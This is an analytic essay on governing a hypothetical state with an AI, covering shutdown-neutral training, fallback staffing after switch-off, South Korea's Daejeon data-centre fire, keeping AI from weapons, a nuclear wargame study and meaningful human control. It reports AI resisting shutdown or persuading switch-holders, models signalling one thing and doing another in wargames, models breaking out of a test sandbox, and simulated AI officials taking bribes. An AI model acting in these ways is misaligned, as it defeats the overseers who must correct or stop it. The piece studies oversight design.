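### How much performance is obedience worth?

Thorstad argues that fear that AI systems will resist shutdown has led researchers to propose solutions that reduce performance too much. His example is a method that trains agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, so that they have no reason to prolong them. Researchers tested it in a game where an agent moves around a grid collecting coins. In one version, the game lasts two moves unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins, but one trained with this method presses it only about half the time, so it often misses the second coin.

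The loss grows with the value of the extra time. If the short game offered 1 coin and the long one 100, the neutral agent would collect 50.5 coins on average and the ordinary agent 100. In a government, a neutral AI might neglect to protect its own servers from a flood because it has no preference against shutting down, and benefit payments would stop when the servers failed.

This is a serious drawback, but Thorstad shows it for only one method. A state could also avoid some of it by giving people the jobs that a neutral AI would neglect. For instance, technicians could maintain the flood defences, and parliament could decide how long the AI stayed in office.

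How much performance a state should give up depends on what it would lose if the AI refused to stop. Suppose a safer design makes the AI's government 5 per cent less valuable each year, while an AI that refused to stop would do enough harm to cancel out 20 years of its government's benefits. The safer design is worth having if it prevents a yearly risk of refusal greater than 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025, or one in 400. Nobody can yet estimate the risk that precisely. Thorstad could fairly reply that no experiment shows it to be that high, but none rules it out.

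That uncertainty should count against installing the AI. Thorstad asks for stronger evidence from people who warn of an existential catastrophe, which is reasonable when they want to redirect money and research. But a state that wants to replace its ministers with an AI has the option of keeping the ministers it has. Soares and colleagues think that failing to make a highly autonomous AI corrigible is reason enough to abandon a project. That standard would be too strict for a coding assistant but is sensible for a national executive.

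The state might not need to start with the most demanding methods. In the experiments, clear instructions that shutdown comes first and signed orders that the AI can verify removed most of the resistance, probably with little loss of performance. But these methods work only after somebody has decided to give the order. To stop the AI from talking people out of that decision, the country might have to forbid it to communicate with anyone who controls the switch, and have independent staff report to them on its conduct. Those reports would be slower and less complete than the AI's own could be, but the AI would have fewer chances to persuade the people who control the switch that nothing was wrong.

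## Dependence: could the state afford to switch it off?

Suppose the invented country's AI stops whenever the right people tell it to and never tries to influence them. They might still leave it running, even after learning that it has been favouring one company, because of what would happen the day after they switched it off. People who had just lost their jobs would get no benefits, importers would be unable to clear medicines through customs, and police stations would get no instructions. Many of the officials who used to do this work would have retired or forgotten how to do it.

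A state can take back the power it has delegated only if it has fallback capacity, meaning the staff, records and procedures to carry on without the AI. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) likewise argues that citizens who can no longer understand, criticise or replace their elected representatives live in a democracy in name only.

### How many officials would it take?

An official who spends 30 minutes on each decision and works 7 hours a day makes 14 decisions. To replace the AI's 100,000 daily administrative decisions, the country would need

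100,000 / 14 ≈ 7,100

trained officials. If one in seven is on holiday or ill at any time, it would need about 8,300. The fifty technicians could make only 700 decisions a day, even if they knew the law.

A country of 10 million people could employ 7,100 officials. At €60,000 each, they would cost about €430 million a year, or €43 per resident. But in a normal year they would appear to do nothing, so a finance minister looking for savings would probably cut them first.

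A smaller reserve could deal with only the urgent cases. If one decision in ten can't wait, about 710 officials would be enough. The other 90,000 decisions a day would pile up, reaching 1.8 million after 20 working days. Software could clear that backlog quickly once it was running again, but even the full 7,100 officials would only keep up with new cases. A small reserve therefore makes sense for a short shutdown, but not for one that turns out to be permanent.

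### The Daejeon fire

The South Korean state suddenly lost many of its computer systems in 2025. On the evening of 26 September, a lithium-ion battery caught fire at the state data centre in Daejeon while workers were moving batteries to the basement. The fire destroyed one server room. The cooling equipment also failed, so staff shut down everything else in the building overnight. In all, 709 systems stopped, according to the official review, *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), by the country's National AI Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회).

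The government first announced that the fire had affected 647 systems. It corrected the number to 709 on 9 October, almost two weeks after the fire, according to Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*. A government that takes that long to count the systems it has lost will find it hard to say in advance which ones it can't do without.

The Korea Times (2025) reported that 436 of the 647 systems in the first count served the public and 211 were internal networks. The emergency rescue service could no longer track callers' locations, and one customer's postal bank debit card stopped working, according to Sakshi Post's *South Korea*, a news agency report. Officials also lost their shared intranet. According to a follow-up report in Sakshi Post, the industry ministry had to use paper forms to book flights and hotels for a delegation negotiating tariffs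 with the United States, and bereaved families had to contact crematoriums one by one.

Some of the improvised methods worked very well. The disease control agency took reports of the most dangerous infections by telephone hotline, and within a day it had set up an ordinary online form for less urgent ones. Health centres recorded 3,913 cases on the form, compared with 4,098 in the official database once it was running again. This worked because doctors and health centres still knew what to report.

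Half of the systems were running again 21 days after the fire, according to Asia Business Daily's *Half of NIRS Fire-Disrupted Systems Restored*. The newspaper reported that all 40 top-priority systems were back by 31 October, after five weeks. The last systems returned on 30 December, after 95 days. The cabinet approved about 178 billion won (roughly US$125 million) in reserve funds for the recovery.

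Some records were never recovered. About 125,000 officials used a shared drive that held 858 terabytes of work files and had no backup, according to Asia Business Daily's *We Will Accelerate Recovery*. The government believed that another system had kept the final versions of reports. If so, the lost files were presumably mostly drafts and working notes, which newcomers need to understand how their colleagues reached a decision.

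Recovery was slow partly because few systems had a duplicate elsewhere. Only 28 of the 647 had a backup server for disasters, and none of the 96 that burned did, according to Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*. The state also relied heavily on outside workers. A former employee told the committee that the agency running the data centre had about 300 officials and 1,000 contractors.

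A state that switched off its governing AI would in some respects be in an easier position than South Korea was after the fire, because its computers and data would survive and it could turn the AI back on. But South Korea's officials still knew how to do their jobs and mainly lacked access to their files. After ten years of AI government, few people in the invented country would know what to do with the files they still had.

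South Korea's main remedy would also be of limited use. The government plans to run its 76 most important systems at two sites so that it can restore them within an hour, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems*. A second copy of a governing AI would help after a fire, but not if officials had switched the AI off because it favoured one company, since the copy would have the same bias.

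South Korea's ranking of its systems would be more useful. The committee proposed restoring the resident register within one hour, disease control within 3 to 12 hours and budget accounts within 1 to 5 days. The invented country could rank its AI's decisions the same way to find the ones that can't wait.

### Skills that nobody notices losing

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a Finnish IT company that gave up well-functioning automation. For over a decade, a program had calculated how much value the company's assets lost and filled in the tax forms. In 2015 the company switched to a general accounting system that left most of this work to people.

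The accountants had trusted the old program so much that they had stopped following how it worked. One could no longer do the calculations by hand, and another had never learned how. They couldn't say which features the new system needed, because they didn't know everything the old one had done. One necessary calculation went undone for a year or more, until somebody noticed that the balance sheet didn't add up.

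They eventually recovered by studying the rules, working backwards from the old program's reports, writing manuals and paying the program's maker for advice. Only three of the people interviewed had used both systems, so this is a small study, but it is valuable because organisations rarely give up automation that works.

Recovery would be harder for a government that had switched off its AI for dishonesty, because it couldn't safely learn from the AI's past decisions. In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) warns that a withdrawn system's classifications can stay in an organisation's records and influence later decisions. For example, if the AI had wrongly marked a benefit applicant as dishonest, the official taking over the case would see that label in the file. Frimpong proposes that organisations follow a set procedure when they withdraw an AI, including a review of its past decisions and remedies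 for people it harmed.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a system does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to take over. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies this to AI agents and adds that newcomers may never learn the skills. The invented country's retired officials could help in the first few years, but eventually there would be nobody who had done the work by hand.

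### Does dependence feed on itself?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that dependence on AI reinforces itself. Once AI speeds up some work, everyone who deals with that work has to move faster, and they can keep up only by using more AI. Systems that began by writing emails end up running supply chains too complex for any person to manage. Meanwhile people lose the skills to take over, so switching the AI off becomes harder. Nobody has to decide to give up control, because each step saves time or money and seems sensible.

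In the invented country, this might begin with building permits. Suppose the AI cuts the wait from six weeks to a minute. Builders stop planning six weeks ahead, so a return to the old wait would bring building sites to a halt. They also use AI to apply for many more permits, since applying is so easy. If the same thing happens across the government and the number of daily decisions doubles, the country needs 14,300 officials in reserve instead of 7,100.

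Hendrycks and colleagues offer no data for this mechanism, but there is some evidence that people's skills decline in a similar way. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) used a case study to build a model in which relying on automation makes people complacent, so they pay less attention to the work and do less to maintain their skills. Workers and managers may not notice the decline. However, the 2018 study also cites work in which automation left people's skills intact or even broadened them.

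The evidence that faster work forces people to automate more is weaker. Hendrycks and colleagues rely largely on the argument that companies that don't use AI lose business to those that do. A pension agency has no competitors, so it could choose to stay slow. Other pressures might replace competition, though. The United Arab Emirates, for example, assesses ministers on how quickly they adopt AI.

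The United States has already tried to remove an AI from a large government department. In March 2026 the Defense Department ordered its staff and contractors to phase out Anthropic's Claude within six months, after the company objected to Claude's use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), some staff deliberately delayed the change, while others went back to searching data by hand in Excel. The head of one contractor estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* says that replacing one model with another takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer.

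*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by September the department was about to finish moving its classified work off Claude. After an appeals court upheld the ban later that month, a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). Hendrycks and colleagues expect dependence to become irreversible eventually, and this case suggests that it hasn't yet. But the department moved its classified work to other AI models, so it became less dependent on Anthropic without becoming less dependent on AI.

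### Alternatives to a single switch

If the only choices are to leave the AI running or to turn everything off, officials will usually leave it running. They are more likely to act on a suspicion if they have a less drastic option.

The country could suspend a single function, for example by taking government contracts away from the AI while it continued to pay pensions. If contracts accounted for 2,000 decisions a day, about 140 officials could take over that work. The engineers would have to keep the functions separate from the start, because suspending tax assessment would also disrupt any benefits that depended on tax data. The responsible minister or a court, acting alone, should be able to suspend a function, since stopping only one limits the damage. A corrupt minister might use this power to stop an investigation of a friend's company, so every suspension should be public and should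 end after a month unless parliament renews it.

The state could go back to an earlier version of the AI with hardly any extra officials, but this would work only if the fault was recent. The old version might not include this year's changes to the tax law, and the state would have to pay to keep old versions tested and ready. Technicians are the best people to propose this step because they can investigate when the fault began. They shouldn't be able to take it alone, though, because an older version may have different instructions, and someone could use it to bring back a funding formula that parliament had rejected. An independent auditor should have to agree, and only versions that parliament has approved should be available.

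A freeze on new orders would let existing payments and permits continue but stop the AI from starting anything new. It would do little harm on the first day, because most pensioners are owed the same amount as last month. The harm would grow as applications piled up, and the state would still need its 710 officials for urgent cases. So two keyholders could order a freeze for only a day, just as they could pause the whole system. They might do this when nobody has had time to investigate an alarm.

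The state could also run each function by hand for one week a year. If the AI's work consisted of 50 functions of equal size, each would need about 140 officials for its week. Around 7,100 people would get a week's practice each year and could spend the rest of the year in other public work, so the practice would take up the equivalent of only about 155 full-time jobs. This would be much cheaper than paying 7,100 people to wait, but service would be slower during the manual weeks, and a week a year may be too little practice for difficult work such as assessing disabilities.

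Manual weeks shouldn't be optional, because managers have good reasons to put them off. An employee of South Korea's state nuclear power company told the committee that realistic drills interrupt services, so they happen only if the head of the organisation is determined to hold them. For its own drills, that company cuts the power to its headquarters without warning. The committee's plan requires agencies with disaster recovery systems to hold a realistic drill at least once a year. Those drills test whether the computers recover, while the invented country would mainly need to test its people. Its law could require the manual weeks, let parliament's auditors choose the dates and allow postponement only in a declared emergency.

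While officials decide cases during a manual week, the AI could decide the same cases without its decisions taking effect. Over five working days, this would give reviewers 10,000 pairs of decisions to compare. The comparison might reveal that the AI had been refusing valid claims from one region for years, even if every monitoring system had missed it.

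## Separation from weapons: what it blocks and what it leaves open

Officials need time to audit a governing AI, suspend part of it or do its work by hand, but a decision to use weapons may leave them no time. A reviewer cannot block a mistaken launch order after the missile has left. The supervised arrangement therefore keeps the AI away from weapons, which a country could do at three levels.

Technical separation means no cable, radio link or user account connects the AI to weapons or the systems that control them. Separation of authority means the armed forces may not act on an order from the AI. Separation from advice means the AI does not contribute to the intelligence or recommendations that people use to decide whether to use force.

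A country can have one kind of separation without the others. If a governing AI emails a general an order to bomb a port and the general obeys, the technical separation is intact but does not prevent the bombing. If only the defence minister may give that order but the AI writes the minister's briefing, the minister has the legal authority to decide but knows little beyond what the briefing contains.

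### Keeping the systems apart

The simplest form of technical separation is physical isolation, often called an air gap. Engineers run the weapons network on its own computers and connect it to nothing else, so an AI in the tax office has no route to it. But staff still have to bring in maps and software updates, usually on portable drives, which can carry malicious code. People can also be wrong about what is connected. For example, Anthropic's models broke into real organisations from a test environment that should have had no internet access.

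Complete isolation is impractical because commanders need civilian information, such as which bridges are closed. A one-way data link can supply it. In a typical design, an optical fibre has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no data can travel back. If the link runs from the ministries to the armed forces, the AI can send road reports, including false ones, but can't see inside the military network. If the link runs the other way, the AI can learn from military sensors without altering them, but it also learns secrets that it could use or leak.

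Two-person authorisation means a weapon fires only after two people have separately confirmed the order, so bribing or deceiving one officer isn't enough to fire it. The rule offers much less protection if both officers rely on the same false warning.

No device can enforce separation from advice, because a governing AI affects what commanders know just by doing its job. In the invented country, the AI runs customs, the border agency and the foreign ministry. If customs reports that a neighbouring state is moving fuel towards the border, the commander may mobilise because of that report, even though the AI never recommended mobilising.

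Armed forces already use AI for advice. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who have written about AI and nuclear stability, told War on the Rocks (2026) that the Pentagon had used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in Iran. They think AI in nuclear operations is a lower priority for the Pentagon. But the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the commander of American nuclear forces as saying in March that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission because it helps analyse large amounts of data.

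Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, warns in its *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that software may give commanders a list of options that leaves out more creative solutions. A president may choose freely among three kinds of strike without ever considering negotiation, because it wasn't on the list.

### A simulated nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied how AI models behave when they have both the weapons and the authority to use them. Three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once.

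In every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced a signal, which said what it intended to do, and separately chose an action, which could be different. Both sides acted at the same time. They chose from a 30-step ladder that ran from complete surrender through sanctions, conventional war and nuclear threats to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

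Payne kept signals separate from actions, which made it possible to measure deception. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time at low levels of conflict. At higher levels, it did more than it had announced in 60 to 70 per cent of cases.

Eight of the 30 steps on the ladder were concessions, from symbolic gestures to surrender, and no model ever chose one. Payne concludes that the models never chose accommodation or withdrawal, only less violence. The mildest action any of them took, in about 7 per cent of choices, was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions. That is a kind of withdrawal, but it counts as the status quo on the ladder.

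The paper uses the study's best-known figure, 95 per cent, for two different things. In one passage, it is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. In another, it is the share of games with "tactical nuclear use", meaning strikes with battlefield weapons. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the first meaning in its headline and quotes Payne using the second.

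Both can be correct, because 20 games out of 21 is 95 per cent either way. But "use" is too strong a word for the second figure, because Payne counted every step on the ladder from the mildest nuclear strike upwards, including two that are only threats. Three times, a model threatened an all-out attack when neither side had yet used a nuclear weapon. If those threats came in three separate games and neither side struck later, 17 of the 21 games, or 81 per cent, included an actual nuclear strike.

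The figure also counts games, not decisions. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models for single recommendations in 76 crisis scenarios and got much lower numbers. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for the Chinese model ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model. But Payne's games lasted almost 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 31 choices between them. If each choice independently had an 8 per cent chance of being nuclear, the probability of at least one in a game would be

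1 − 0.92³¹ ≈ 0.92

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because a nuclear threat that is unlikely in any one decision can still be likely over a long crisis.

GPT-5.2 escalated far more often when games had a deadline. In games without one, it reached the level of nuclear use 17 per cent of the time and lost all four of its games against other models. In games that ended after 12 to 20 turns, it reached that level every time and won six out of eight. Claude won six out of six games without a deadline but only two out of six with one, although its own behaviour hardly changed. It had predicted that GPT-5.2 would remain restrained. Real crises often have deadlines, so a state that tested GPT-5.2 only in exercises without them would have thought it much safer than it was.

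Payne acknowledges that the deadlines may not be the whole explanation, because they came with different stories. In one scenario, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, they were told that, with the regime's existence at stake, "all options must be considered".

The rules favoured escalation too. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a big enough lead won the game. Some scenarios also included a warning that backing down would make allies defect, so a model that never made concessions may just have been playing to win.

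Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice without choosing it, because the game simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a nuclear-level action with one up to three steps higher. A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises the paper for glossing over this in places, such as where it describes GPT as "willing" to go that far.

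The most important limitation is that no people played the same game. Payne calls the rates of nuclear use very high by historical standards, but real leaders have not faced these rules. Ministers given the same instructions might have escalated just as often. An earlier experiment, which Jensen and colleagues cite, compared models with national security experts in a wargame between the United States and China. It found that the models could be more aggressive, but that game had no nuclear options.

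Payne's study is therefore weak evidence that AI leaders are more warlike than human ones. It is better evidence that a model's restraint can depend on its circumstances, which is a good reason not to give AI models authority over weapons.

Jensen and colleagues' results also cast doubt on AI advice. When they asked a model the same escalation question five times, with the options in random order, all five answers agreed in only 43 per cent of cases. A defence minister who asked once would not know whether asking again would produce a different recommendation. The language a model reasons in may also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne ran every game in English, and Jensen and colleagues report that paper's finding that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

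### What governments have promised

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. These promises mostly amount to separation of authority. In November 2024, for example, the United States and China affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That wording allows AI to help with everything that comes before the decision.

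France and the United Kingdom have gone further, promising to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. "Informing" covers the advice that leaders receive, but an analyst who reads an AI's summary and passes it on would presumably count as involved.

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (Resolution 80/23, 2025) quotes both statements. It demands human control and oversight of the systems that command nuclear weapons and carry communications about them, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that these systems will not, on their own, initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons. The resolution isn't legally binding, and it doesn't ask states to keep AI out of these systems.

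The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) lists the United States, Russia, France, the United Kingdom, Israel and North Korea among the opponents. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command. Russia wanted the nuclear-armed states to discuss the subject among themselves first. Pakistan thought the text missed some of the risks. These objections suggest that governments willing to promise human control are reluctant to let other countries define it. None of the objections amounts to a wish to let AI launch weapons.

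Later efforts have not changed this. In May 2026, negotiators at a Non-Proliferation Treaty conference dropped a reference to human control from their draft declaration, and the conference ended without agreeing on a declaration, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). On 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control and warned about AI in early warning systems, which supply the information leaders would act on. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026).

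States are discussing autonomous weapons in separate talks. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) defines these as weapons that select and attack targets based on sensor data rather than human input. On 21 November 2026, states meeting in Geneva gave a group of experts two years to develop an international instrument on these weapons and recommend whether it should be binding.

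The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, and the conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the Red Cross, which called the outcome a missed opportunity because 163 states had supported negotiations a month earlier. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, welcomed the agreement and said a binding treaty was still possible.

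The nuclear promises cover only nuclear weapons, and the Geneva talks concern machines that pick targets, so neither would stop the invented country from putting its AI in charge of an army. For example, neither would apply if the AI ordered an invasion and human soldiers picked every target. International law already forbids wars of aggression, whoever orders them, but the country would need its own constitution to deny the AI command of the army.

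### What an AI could do without an army

An AI without weapons can still do grave harm, though supporters of the supervised arrangement might argue otherwise. The invented country's AI has no link to the armed forces, but it directs the police, who carry guns in most countries, so it can send armed people to somebody's home. It also runs the borders, so it can wrongly deport a refugee.

Budgets can cause more deaths than the police do. If 1 per cent of the invented country's 10 million people die each year, that is 100,000 deaths. A health budget that raised this number by 1 per cent would cause another 1,000 deaths a year, and no doctor could identify which deaths it had caused.

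Emergency powers are especially dangerous because a government can use them against the other safeguards. An AI that could declare an emergency might detain journalists and postpone the election that would have removed it. Appointments can weaken the safeguards more slowly. If the AI chooses the chief of police and the heads of the audit office and the electoral commission, within a few years the people who are supposed to check it will owe it their jobs. AI officials in simulated governments also took bribes and falsified records without needing an army.

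A governing AI that controls no weapons could still start a war through diplomacy. On Payne's escalation ladder, the first four steps up from the status quo are formal protests, the recall of an ambassador, limited sanctions and comprehensive sanctions. The AI could take all four in a week. By the time the human commander had to decide anything, the neighbouring state might have mobilised, and backing down might look more dangerous than it had at the start.

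The AI could also influence the people who do command weapons. After ten years of accurate reports about the border, a general would have good reason to believe the next one. That makes Claude's behaviour in Payne's games worrying, because it was reliable when the stakes were low and misleading when they were high. But the games' rules allowed deception, and Payne didn't test whether it would work on real officers. An AI that set the military budget could also win officers' support without deceiving anyone, by raising their pay.

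Separating the AI from weapons still prevents the harms that are fastest and hardest to undo. In one of Payne's games, Gemini chose full nuclear war on the fourth turn. A bad health budget takes months to cause harm, and in that time auditors may notice, a court may suspend it or parliament may restore the money. The fifty technicians could plausibly discover a widespread fault within a day, which is soon enough to correct pension payments but far too late to stop a missile.

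This reply justifies keeping the AI away from weapons, but it doesn't justify relaxing the other safeguards, since slow harm can still be irreversible. Some civilian powers can also do harm nearly as fast as weapons. Opening a dam's floodgates can drown a town, and cutting off electricity during a cold winter can kill people within days. The invented country should isolate the controls for these systems too and require two people to confirm any drastic use of them.

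### Who would command the armed forces?

The supervised arrangement leaves military command to people but doesn't specify which ones. If the generals answered to nobody, they would control the country's only armed force and could shut down the AI that governed it. Democracies normally put an elected civilian above the generals to prevent them from taking over. In the invented country, voters or parliament would have to choose this civilian, because a commander appointed by the AI would depend on it. Parliament would also need to set the military budget and approve senior promotions.

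The commander would need sources of information other than the AI, such as a small intelligence service and diplomats who report directly. The service could ask another company's model for a second opinion. Jensen and colleagues compared 28 pairs of models and found statistically significant differences in how the two models responded to escalation scenarios in 27 of them, so the second model might well disagree with the first. The service's analysts would have to ask each question several times, since one answer reveals little about what a model tends to recommend.

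Keeping the governing AI out of military advice may let an enemy that uses AI more freely react faster. To that extent, the objection that AI benefits military command is reasonable. However, speed helps only if the information is right. Mennesson and Harjani point out that developers have little data for training and testing AI on nuclear command, so a system that does well in simulations could raise false alarms in a real crisis.

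The civilian AI and the human commander could also work against each other. Suppose a neighbouring state masses troops on the border. The AI promises that the country won't mobilise if the troops leave within three days. The commander suspects a trick and calls up the reserves. The neighbour sees this, concludes that the promise was a lie and attacks. Both the AI and the commander acted within their powers, but their conflicting decisions made war more likely.

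If the AI could overrule the military commander, it would have authority over the use of force and would no longer be separated from weapons. If the commander could overrule the AI on military matters only, the AI could still make promises or threats that the commander would refuse to carry out. Parliament could settle such disputes in three days, but not within an hour.

It would be safer to give the elected commander the final say on force and a veto over any diplomatic step that could lead to war, including sanctions, ultimatums and promises about security. The AI could still draft these measures and explain their likely consequences, but it would lose control over a large part of foreign policy. Elected people should also control armed police operations and emergency powers, because these are among the decisions that a human has to make.

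The commander should not also control the off switch. Someone with both powers could shut down the civilian government and rule through the army. But the people who hold the switch would have to warn the commander before using it, because a hostile neighbour might take advantage of the first day of a shutdown to attack.

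## Meaningful human control: does supervision amount to it in practice?

In the invented country, technicians inspect the AI, a small group can switch it off and an elected commander keeps it away from weapons. Whether this amounts to control depends on what control requires, a question campaigners against autonomous weapons had to face early because a soldier can be formally in charge of a weapon that picks its own targets. The campaign group Article 36 championed the principle of "meaningful human control", which holds that people, rather than computers, must stay in control of important decisions about lethal force and be morally responsible for them.

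The principle of meaningful human control was popular, but policymakers and engineers had no detailed account of what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offered one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They adapted a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, on which you are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is your own. The first condition may fail when someone with a severe phobia of going outside sees a good reason to help an injured person in the street but is unable to do it.

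### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control. Tracking means that a system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and would act differently if those reasons or the facts changed. Tracing means that what the system does can be traced to at least one designer or user who understands it and accepts moral responsibility for it.

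A system can get good results by relying on the wrong signal. One program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by looking for snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. A governing AI might similarly learn to close ports when newspapers report an outbreak rather than when a disease is spreading. Its record would look excellent until the newspapers missed an outbreak or reported a false one.

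Tracing can lead back to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash but is responsible for it because they chose to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to pilots, who normally defer to a collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency. Before flying, a pilot has a duty to check that the cockpit will let them do what they ought to, and the designers have a duty to make that check possible. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, adds that a company can't achieve tracing by arbitrarily naming somebody responsible, because that person needs suitable training and a practical way to act.

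Neither condition requires a person to approve every decision. The Finnish transport agency's software probably meets both without anyone watching, because people wrote its rules for reasons they can explain, and officials answer for those rules. A person can also be in the loop and control very little. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an operator who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on. The legal authority to refuse, or even a veto that stops the machine, wouldn't help this operator without information on which to base a refusal. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* likewise calls an operator's presence too loose a standard for weapons, since operators often have little time and incomplete information.

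Not all researchers accept these two conditions as the definition. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health*, a review of the medical literature, found that the two conditions come up often but that writers disagree on which conditions are essential. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account also leaves open whose reasons a system should track. They accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals, so a dictator's AI might qualify.

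Kozlovski raises the further problem that the relevant reasons may not favour a single answer. Suppose the invented country can afford either a new hospital or ten new schools, and there are good reasons for both. An AI that picks the hospital hasn't ignored any reason, but the reasons didn't determine its choice. Many cabinet decisions are like this. Elected people have most cause to keep these decisions for themselves, because each is a commitment about what kind of country to have, and somebody should be able to lose office over it.

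### Twenty-four minutes for each order

Suppose one minister in the invented country has to approve all 20 of the AI's daily orders. An eight-hour day allows 24 minutes for each if the minister does nothing else.

Twenty-four minutes is long enough to read a short summary, check that it names a law permitting the order, and ask the AI a question or two. The minister might notice that an order breaks an election promise. But that is too short a time to examine the infection data behind a port closure, or to call hospitals to find out how much insulin they have. If the AI left insulin out of the summary, the minister would probably not think of it.

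Sweden's cabinet decides slightly more matters a day than this, and few people would say it has lost control of the country. But several ministers share the work, and officials who know each case prepare it. A Swedish minister with doubts can call in the official who wrote the draft and another who opposed it. In the invented country, the AI has replaced most of these people.

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, recently defended a milder version of this arrangement. Lynch reports in *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction* that Narayan, asked about a report that officials use AI to write policy papers, said AI should do basic research and writing so that people can focus on judgment. This works if the official already knows the subject. An official who doesn't would have acquired that judgment by doing the research, and may not be able to tell when the AI has left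 out the best argument against a policy.

How often the minister blocks an order is a poor measure of the minister's control. At 20 orders a day and 250 working days a year, the AI drafts 5,000 orders a year. Suppose the minister blocks 50 of them, or 1 per cent. Perhaps only 50 were bad and the minister caught them all, or perhaps 100 were bad and the minister missed half. The AI might also have learned what the minister will sign, either by learning the minister's real priorities or by learning which details to leave out. A low rate of overrides is consistent with all of these. A high rate wouldn't prove much either, since a minister could block every tenth order without reading it.

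To tell these cases apart, somebody has to re-examine orders that the minister approved. Suppose a panel of former officials spends a day on each of 300 orders, chosen at random, and finds nothing wrong. If 1 per cent of the approved orders were bad, the chance of such a clean result would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so the true rate is probably below 1 per cent. But 1 per cent of the 4,950 approved orders is about 50. Even after 300 days of work, the panel couldn't rule out that the minister was missing nearly half of the bad orders. It would do better to concentrate on orders that could kill people or cost a great deal of money.

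The panel could check tracking more directly by changing the facts it gives the AI. It could present the same outbreak twice, once with a month's supply of insulin in the hospitals and once with three days' supply, and see whether the port closure changes. It could also replace the shipping company's name with a party donor's, which should make no difference.

Tracing is harder to achieve. The technicians understand the system but have no authority over port closures, while the minister accepts responsibility but doesn't understand how the AI reached its decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's pilot suggests how to hold the minister responsible fairly. It would be unfair to blame the minister for missing the insulin problem in 24 minutes, but the minister can answer for accepting a job that allows only 24 minutes per order, and the legislators can answer for designing it.

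The obvious remedy is to spend more time on each order. If each one needs half a day of review, 20 orders a day would occupy ten ministers full time. The country would then be back to a fairly ordinary cabinet, with an AI drafting its business. The 100,000 administrative decisions are easier to bring under meaningful human control, at least where parliament has approved clear rules and officials test whether the AI follows them.

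### Would the state still need its citizens?

Even ministers with plenty of time might gradually lose interest in serving the public. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI seizing power. Their argument about the state has five steps:

1. States serve their citizens partly because they depend on them for taxes, labour, soldiers and everyday cooperation with the law.
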